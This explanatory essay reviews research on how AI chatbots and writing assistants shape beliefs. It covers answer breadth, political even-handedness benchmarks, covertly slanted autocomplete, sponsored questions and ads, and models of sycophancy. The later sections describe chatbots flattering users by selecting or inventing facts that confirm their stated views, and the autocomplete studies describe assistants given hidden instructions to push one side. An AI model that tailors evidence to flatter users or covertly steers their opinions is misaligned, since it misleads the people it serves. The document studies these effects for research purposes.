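The researchers had 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". They assigned the replies at random, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards, the groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

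The query itself could have influenced people by hinting at what the researchers expected. To check this, researchers showed 251 people the same page, but the participants thought they were seeing Google results for different caffeine queries. Their beliefs did not differ by query. Another experiment found an effect on behaviour. Undergraduates in the Netherlands searched Google for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

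A narrow answer can look like sycophancy even if the model had no information about the user's beliefs. For example, someone who suspects that nuclear energy is dangerous asks about its dangers, receives an accurate list and comes away more convinced. An equally worried user who asked about "the effects of nuclear energy" might have received quite a different answer.

Operators can set how broad a chatbot's answers are. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two ChatGPT-based chatbots a question about how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both kept their answers to about 250 words. People who received the broad answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40, and rated their answers as useful and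 relevant as the other group did.

This shows that breadth changes beliefs, but not that it makes them more accurate. If the evidence showed that most mental abilities decline with age, an instruction to give pros and cons could leave people too optimistic. An experiment with Google gives better evidence about belief updating because it recorded people's views about caffeine before and after they searched. Among people who used their own search terms, a one-point difference in belief before searching went with a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those who had to search for both benefits and risks. Broader results made people rely somewhat less on their earlier beliefs, though those beliefs still mattered a great deal.

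A second search did not weaken the link between users' earlier and later beliefs. Asking people, before they searched, how the opposite search term might have changed their views roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. A broader default has the advantage of requiring no effort from the user.

### How laboratories test for political even-handedness

Developers test for political slant with methods that resemble the sycophancy tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A pair might ask about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side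 and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Separate measures record how often a model acknowledges the opposing view and how often it refuses to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The set-ups also differed, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic had recently added instructions to be even-handed to Claude's prompt, and it found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

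Readers may distrust a Claude model's grades of other Claude models, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader penalizes evasive responses.

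Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards in fields such as biology. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%. The gains came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish much between the best models.

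Most of the pairs ask for help with one side's case, so they don't reveal much about how a model answers a question that takes no side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that does include such questions. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, which are:

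- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to engage for no good reason

Uneven coverage, one of the three most common faults OpenAI found, is the closest to framing as Shu and colleagues studied it. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts affected them most. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, an earlier reasoning model.

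OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. This figure is easy to misread because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI excluded answers based on web search, so the test does not measure slant from the choice of sources.

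Neither company measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. The ChatGPT replies that Leung and Urminsky used would probably have earned some credit for acknowledging the opposing view, yet they still shifted people's opinions by half a standard deviation. A caveat near the end of an answer may satisfy a grader but do little to reduce the answer's effect on readers' opinions.

### Whether a neutral default can be defined

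Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and tests use different standards. Anthropic compares a model's answers to opposing requests, OpenAI applies a written standard, and Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia. The same answer could therefore pass one test and fail another. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not get a perfect score from its grader.

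Suppose nine out of ten good studies find a food additive safe and one finds a risk. An answer that gives each side equal space makes the risk look far better supported than it is. An answer that divides the space according to the evidence gives the risk one sentence in ten, and a parent worried about that one study may call the answer one-sided. Most scientists would prefer the second answer, and so would anyone who uses *m*, the point that the evidence supports, as the standard.

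Now suppose the user asks whether the government should ban the additive. The answer depends on the studies but also on how much risk people should be free to take, which counting studies can't settle. An operator could give each position space in proportion to its public support, but then the neutral answer would differ between countries and change whenever opinion shifted. It could present only the main parties' positions, but that would leave out everyone else's. Questions like this have no agreed *m* from which to measure a tilt.

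Some framings are still worse than others. A model that writes a persuasive essay for one party and refuses to write one for the other fails almost any standard of fairness, and so does one that omits a well-established fact because it embarrasses one side. Tests can detect such failures, but they can't identify a single correct order and emphasis for answers that avoid them. Anthropic says of its own method that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass, because even balanced answers differ in their wording.

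The lack of a definition has also become a legal problem. A July 2025 executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of the US government, but Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that it was unclear how companies could comply.

### Recommendations when the user states no preference

The simplest way to check whether a model leans politically is to make it choose. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported on a study in which Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt included no stated preference and required the model to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on fewer than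 10% of the races.

The local electorate made some difference. In heavily Democratic districts, Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 cases (65%), well below its overall rate. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Part of the tilt may also come from the pages the models found. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X, which belongs to the same company as Grok, in 41%.

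OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The field audit before the midterms partly supports this objection. The Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. However, McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) said that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), four out of five chatbots in NPR's own test produced a list of candidates when pushed.

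The forced choices also show that an even-handedness score reveals little about a model's preferences. Grok 4, an earlier model than Grok 4.7, scored 96% on Anthropic's test. A high score is compatible with a strong preference, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still name the same party's candidate whenever it has to pick one. The Convovo study did not address whether such a preference also affects the emphasis of a model's ordinary answers.

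There is much less evidence about products. The nearest measurements come from Grossman and colleagues, who included questions such as "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?" For product questions like this one, on average only about 10% of the pages cited by either AI Overviews or Gemini were cited by both. Across all types of query, the overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary Google search did.

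A shopper who asks Gemini may therefore get advice based on different reviews than an overview uses, even though both are Google products. Sources are only indirect evidence of what a chatbot recommends, because two systems can read different reviews and still suggest the same lamp. Measuring a default recommendation would require something like the Convovo study for shopping, asking many chatbots the same neutral question many times and counting the brands they name.

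## How autocomplete and suggested questions influence writing and opinion

A chatbot's answer appears under the chatbot's name, and the user can weigh it as outside advice. Suggestion features instead offer words for the user to send as their own. Someone who accepts a suggested half-sentence against the death penalty has both read that view and stated it, and experiments have found that this can change the opinion the person later reports.

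### How autocomplete produces a suggestion

Autocomplete gives a language model the text before the cursor, and sometimes nearby material such as the email the user is answering. The model continues the text, and the software usually shows the continuation in grey until the user accepts it or keeps typing.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing assistant that the researchers built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the text to the model, and a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear less than a second later. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or request another.

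The software also put a hidden line before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When writers argued firmly for the opposite side, the model continued their argument anyway, as a text predictor would, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the writer had already begun the sentence.

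Suggestions can also be slanted without hidden instructions. Training makes some continuations more likely than others, and *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which suggestion models favoured positive language and made people's writing more positive. Filters could also introduce a slant, for example if a company blocked unflattering suggestions about named products to avoid complaints.

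### From seeing a suggestion to keeping it

Bhat and colleagues studied what writers do with suggestions by having 19 people write about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. Each writer then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

The suggestions first took over the writers' attention. People normally search their memory for something to say before they put it into words, but the suggested sentences appeared while the writers were still searching. One writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same writer tried typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

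When writers then decided whether to accept a suggestion, many kept it if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept it if it merely didn't contradict their argument. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," said one. Writers were more likely to accept polished prose, which some took as a sign of expertise. One writer came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing tab before reading the whole suggestion. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

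Writers then shortened the suggestions they had accepted, replaced words and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the idea. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some writers who disagreed with one went on to argue against it. Writers generally felt in control because they could delete anything, although they couldn't control which ideas appeared on the screen.

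Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than writers without one. Reading and judging the suggestions probably used up much of the time that accepting them saved.

People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. For a topic that would otherwise appear in one essay in five, that would mean one in two. Some of this association must come from the writing influencing the suggestions, because a model that continues the writer's text will suggest more about loneliness to someone who has already mentioned it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People using the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those using the favourable one wrote more about global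 connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

### The first large experiment

In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply, on a mock Reddit page, to a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had a writing assistant that favoured social media, and a third had one that criticised it. Another 500 people judged which side the sentences in the replies supported.

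Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The average shift in the essays was about d = 0.5. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. People's opinions shifted less than half as much as their writing, with effect sizes of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

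Convenience explains part of the change in the essays, but probably not all of it. Paid participants might have accepted text just to finish quickly, and the fastest writers shifted the most, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. But people who spent four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant could already have affected their answers. The experiment also covered a single topic, on which most people do not hold fixed views.

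### Attitude shifts on more contested issues

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, extended it to more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

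People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so learning new arguments can't explain the whole shift. The rest of the explanation is less clear, but it may be that autocomplete fits an argument to the sentence someone is writing and presents it just as they pause, while a reader can skim a list and forget it.

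The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggestions, which suggests that refusing every suggestion offers little protection. This evidence is weaker than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because these users chose to reject the text and may have differed from the others from the start.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. If someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant might suggest adding that it should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people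 who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change.

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

To test whether people are influenced because they don't notice the slant, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about it before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation, but it matches the earlier finding that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it.

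The experiments weren't designed to identify what caused the shift, but Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations. People may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, they may infer their attitude from their own text, or arguments for one side may come to mind more easily afterwards. A general warning doesn't change what people have written or which arguments they remember, so it could fail under any of these explanations. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which fits the third explanation best, although they could have put suggested ideas into their own words. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each slanted suggestion to work.

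### What a slanted assistant shows about ordinary products

These experiments show that autocomplete can change opinions, but not how much Gmail or a phone keyboard changes them. In the 2023 experiment, the share of full-sentence suggestions supporting the intended side exceeded the share opposing it by at least 80 percentage points, and opinions shifted by about d = 0.2. If a product leaned by 8 points and the effect shrank in proportion, the shift would be about 0.02, and an experiment would need roughly 39,000 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Proportional shrinking is an assumption, because the experiments tested a strong slant and no assistant, but nothing in between.

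Real products could also have a larger effect than a single laboratory session, because people use them every day and millions share the same model. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. His point holds only if the shifts in opinion last and change votes, and the experiments didn't measure either.

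AI assistants can affect what people write even when nobody has told them to support a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it to reflect their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the drafts, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

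Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The overall distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model started from the writer's full paragraph.

This differs from the one-sided slant in the autocomplete experiments. It resembles a value of *s* above 1 in the earlier formula, because the text exaggerates whatever position the writer already holds. However, Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, and a clear paragraph may seem more extreme than a vague one by the same person. Writers disliked the idea of appearing more extreme, but pop-up warnings about it did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the drafts.

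### Suggested questions and closing offers

A suggested question affects what the user reads by changing what the user asks. A company can produce these questions by giving a language model the conversation and instructing it to write a few likely next questions. A closing offer, such as an offer to draft the hospital worker's resignation letter, is usually part of the reply, so post-training shapes it along with the rest of the text. Opening prompts appear before the user has typed anything, so the software must choose them from a prepared list or generate them from other information, such as stored memories.

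The company also has to decide how to rank suggestions. If it counts clicks, "How do I negotiate a higher salary?" may beat a question about the hospital pension, even though the pension matters more to the decision. Choosing suggestions that lengthen the conversation, complete the user's task or sell a product would give different results again. OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* not to optimise for time spent, which rules out one goal but doesn't settle how the company would rank two suggested questions.

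In an interview with S&P Global (2024), the AI search company Perplexity described its related questions as a popular feature and said that 40% of questions had a follow-up. That figure doesn't measure the feature's influence, because many people would have asked another question anyway. Measuring it would require hiding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing what they asked next with what everyone else asked.

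The evidence that suggested questions affect beliefs is therefore indirect. Leung and Urminsky found that the wording of a query can shift people's beliefs, so a suggested question could do the same if it led people to ask about only the benefits or only the risks. There is no figure for how often people click on a question they would not have asked themselves. The autocomplete experiments can't be used to estimate this because their participants were writing opinions, not looking for information. Nor do they establish whether an offer at the end of a reply makes people more likely to go through with a decision, such as resigning.

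### Sponsored questions and advertising

In the same interview, Perplexity explained how it could sell this space. Chanel could pay to show someone researching handbags a question about why the brand has such enduring appeal. The answer would be the same as if the person had thought of the question. But the question presupposes the appeal, so an honest answer can still serve the advertiser.

Perplexity began showing sponsored follow-up questions to American users in late 2024. They were labeled "sponsored", and Perplexity generated the answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*. One question, quoted in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions*, asked how to use the job site Indeed to improve a job search. Perplexity started phasing out advertising in 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity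 Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*, the company's executives have no plans to pursue more ads because users need to believe they are getting the best possible answer.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Ads can appear for adults on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. They are labelled and appear below the reply, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

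ChatGPT's ad system chooses an ad by its expected relevance and results, and advertisers' bids help determine which eligible ad comes first. It considers the topic and intent of the current conversation and, if the user allows personalised ads, past chats and memories. A separate language model uses several messages to interpret what the user wants and runs the auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). OpenAI excludes ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, and it doesn't accept political advertising. The hospital worker who asks about a job offer could presumably still see an ad for a recruitment site.

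Ads are on by default. Turning off personalisation doesn't remove them, because the system can still use the current conversation to choose them. Free users can remove ads in the settings, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says the ads run on separate systems, advertisers can't alter replies, and the chat model can't see an ad unless the user shares it. If the separation works as described, it prevents advertisers from influencing answers in the most direct way. Outsiders could check by comparing replies on free accounts with and without ads, but this would miss any change that affected both. An ad can also influence what a user buys without changing the reply above it.

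In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing a newer format called Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. This is closer to open persuasion than a sponsored question is, provided that users remember whose agent they are talking to.

By early 2026, other companies had adopted different policies on ads in chatbots. Google allowed targeted offers in AI Mode, its conversational search feature, but disputed reports that ads would come to its Gemini chatbot that year, according to EMARKETER. AI News' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic had promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude and advertised the decision during the Super Bowl.

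## How selective agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Users who know that an advertiser sponsors an agent can allow for the advertiser's interest in a sale. A chatbot that picks true facts to suit them is harder to allow for, because every fact they check is true and they don't see the ones it left out. Researchers have modeled mathematically how a perfectly logical person would reason in this position. They reach different conclusions about how much harm the selection does, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the user knows.

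### Four facts out of ten

Suppose a user thinks her business idea has an even chance of working. Ten true and independent facts bear on it, four in favour and six against. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that the idea will work, and each unfavourable one halves them. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, all ten facts give

1 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4

That means odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. If a chatbot mentions only the four favourable facts and she takes them for a fair sample, she arrives at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The chatbot hasn't lied and her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the facts it mentioned are typical of the ones it left out.

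She could correct this if she knew that there were ten facts in all and that the chatbot passes on every favourable fact and no others. She could then infer that the other six were unfavourable and arrive at 20%. She needs to know the total because, if there had been only five facts, the same four favourable ones would leave just one against her idea, and the right answer would be 89%.

A limit on the length of the reply makes her task harder. Suppose the chatbot has room for four facts and picks favourable ones whenever it can. If she sees four favourable facts, she can infer only that the pool contained at least four favourable ones. If the pool contained ten facts in total, she should be 69% confident that the idea is good. If it contained 50, she should stay at about 50%, because even a bad idea would almost always have four facts in its favour.

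Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, had people play a game in which a sender saw a hidden number and noisy evidence about it, and could show some of that evidence to a receiver. The receiver tried to guess the number, while the sender gained from a high guess. The sender could show at most one or three pieces of evidence, depending on the version of the game. The pool of evidence was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50 pieces.

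In the classic theory of disclosure, hiding evidence fails when the sender could have shown all of it, because the receiver assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. This reasoning does not hold when senders have more evidence than they can show. Most senders in the experiment picked the most favourable pieces, but a minority did not do so when the hidden number was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving the receiver.

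The receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, so they understood that the sender was selecting. Their guesses were still too high in every version of the game, even though they knew the size of the pool and the limit, which chatbot users usually don't. Some people may not adjust for selection at all. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a substantial fraction of participants treated the average of the information they saw as the average of all the information.

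### A model of a long conversation

In February 2026 Kartik Chandra and three colleagues published a simulation of what selection could do over many rounds, which PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes in detail. A user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

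1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot replies. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
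4. The user revises her belief with Bayes' rule.

The users and bots form four levels. The impartial bot, at the bottom, never flatters. The naive user assumes she is talking to that bot. The sycophantic bot chooses its replies to validate the naive user. The suspicious user, at the top, knows how the sycophantic bot works but not how often it flatters. At first she considers every value of *π* equally likely, and after each reply she revises both her estimate of *π* and her belief about vaccines.

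The naive user treats every reply as a fair report, so each one shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60/40) toward or away from the false claim. The simulation counts a "catastrophic" spiral when she becomes 99% sure of that claim, which takes 12 more misleading replies than truthful ones. An impartial bot rarely produces such an imbalance, but a bot that is always sycophantic does so in half of all conversations, because its replies contain no information about vaccines and only amplify whichever opinion she states early on.

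Even at *π* = 10%, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every value of *π* above zero. Tailoring the falsehoods to the user therefore made spirals more common.

### Why true facts and suspicion don't fully protect

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first restricted the bot to true facts, as a developer might try to do by making a chatbot answer from retrieved sources. The second replaced the naive user with the suspicious one. The table shows how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim.

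| | Naive user | Suspicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Rises with *π*, reaching 50% | No more than about 1.5%, but above the impartial bot's rate for *π* from 10% to 50% |
| Bot reports only true facts | Lower, but above the impartial bot's rate even at *π* = 10% | No more than about 1.5%, but above the impartial bot's rate for *π* of 20% or more |

In the model, true facts can mislead a naive user. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic but factual bot can support her if at least one of its two facts points that way. This has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial bot. When she says that vaccines are safe, the bot can support her 84% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, she states it so often that the next fact is more likely to support it than to correct it. Three more facts for the false claim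 than against it are enough to take her past that point.

A user who knew the bot always did this could correct for it. After she has called vaccines dangerous, she should multiply the odds of danger by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5 when the bot reports a fact that agrees with her. When it reports a fact that contradicts her, she should give it more weight than usual and divide the odds by 2.25, because the bot does this only when it has no agreeing fact to offer.

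The suspicious user doesn't know how often the bot flatters her (*π*), so she has to infer it from the same replies that teach her about vaccines. A run of agreement could mean that the bot is flattering her or that she is right. If the bot flatters constantly, she soon notices and discounts its replies, so she learns little about vaccines and stays near 50% confidence. If it flatters only some of the time, she partly trusts its replies, and an unlucky run can still convince her of the false claim. Selected truths misled her more effectively than invented claims, probably because they leave fewer signs of flattery.

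These rates are still low for a mathematical reason. A reasoner who starts at even odds, and is right about how the evidence reaches her, will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of *π* that she considers possible. This is roughly the error rate that 99% confidence should imply. The suspicious user's spirals therefore show that sycophancy makes evidence less reliable, not that her reasoning has failed. The large failures all occur with the naive user, who reasons logically but is wrong about the source of her evidence.

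The simulation also can't show how often real users spiral. Its user never consults anyone else, and the researchers chose its parameters for plausibility instead of estimating them from conversations. According to PPC Land, they based their rough range of 50–70% for *π* in real systems on work by Fanous and colleagues. But Fanous and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers after an objection, not how often a chatbot picks the most flattering fact available.

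### More certain but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion without simulating a conversation. Their user has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and spreads her belief over several hypotheses. She picks one, *h*\*, with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example from the world, and over many rounds she would approach the truth. A sycophantic one generates an example, *d*₁, that would be typical if *h*\* were true. If she treats it as an example from the world, then for every hypothesis *h*,

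average of *P*(*h* given *d*₀ and *d*₁) = *P*(*h* given *d*₀)

The average is over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might receive. The two sides are equal because the chatbot's examples follow exactly the pattern she already expects. She expects each kind of example in proportion to her confidence in the hypothesis behind it, and she states hypotheses in the same proportion. The chatbot's replies therefore can't move her beliefs in any direction on average.

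Selective agreement can make users more certain without making them more accurate. Imagine 100 people who each give the correct explanation a 20% chance. About 20 of them will name it, and the other 80 will name a wrong one. If each person keeps receiving examples that fit the explanation they named, nearly all 100 will become convinced, but only about 20 will be right. The result could be worse if people always named the explanation they thought most likely, because then everyone might name the same wrong one.

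To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

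Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose sequences in different ways.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
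| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot and the chatbot told to confirm the user's guess produced statistically equivalent results. People who used the default chatbot were 23.6 percentage points less likely to find the rule than people who saw random sequences, and they were far more confident. About seven in ten people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but most of them had learned that their first guess was doubtful.

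A fifth chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share in the default group. This hints that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise did. An example that contradicts a person's guess may not be enough to lead them to the rule. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up by equal steps", while a list of random even numbers would soon rule out both.

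Some comparisons in the experiment are weak. The default chatbot's disadvantage against the contradicting one was only just significant in a one-sided test, and the difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. Every participant used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the default is worse than working alone. The puzzle was brief and abstract, and participants had little chance to learn how the chatbot picked its examples. This last limitation matters most because the opposing argument depends on users having learned what to expect.

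### Users who expect a slant

An appendix to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes users who know that chatbots shift their advice towards users' views and who correct for it. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to invest in shares. One leans towards $700 and the other towards $300. The chatbot's best estimate is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's leaning, so it suggests $600 to the first and $400 to the second.

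If both users expect a $100 shift, both work out that the chatbot's real estimate is $500. If they give equal weight to that estimate and their own view, they end at $600 and $400, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $200. In general,

change in the gap = *w* × (2(*v* − *e*) − *G*)

where *w* is the weight that users give to the advice, *v* is the actual slant, *e* is the slant they expect, and *G* is the gap at the start. The table applies the formula to the two investors.

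| Actual slant | Expected slant | Final choices | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| $200 | $200 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| $200 | $100 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $100 | none | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $250 | none | $725 and $275 | $450 |

The first two rows show that doubling the slant makes no difference if users expect it. Only the unexpected part affects their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann assume that users are right about the average slant but not about every reply. An unusually sycophantic chatbot therefore still pushes people towards their own leanings, even though advice brings them together on average.

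Sycophancy can do harm even when users have correct expectations about it. If the slant varies unpredictably, users can't tell how much of a given reply to discount, so they should give the advice less weight, and they learn less from the same information. If the user's initial view and the chatbot's information are equally uncertain, the advice deserves a weight of one half when the slant is constant, but only a third when the slant adds the same amount of uncertainty again.

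The model also represents advice as a single number, which a user can correct by subtracting $100. If a chatbot instead gives her four of ten facts, she can't work out the missing six unless she knows how many facts there were and how the chatbot chose among them. Slanted recommendations should therefore be easier to discount than slanted selections of evidence.

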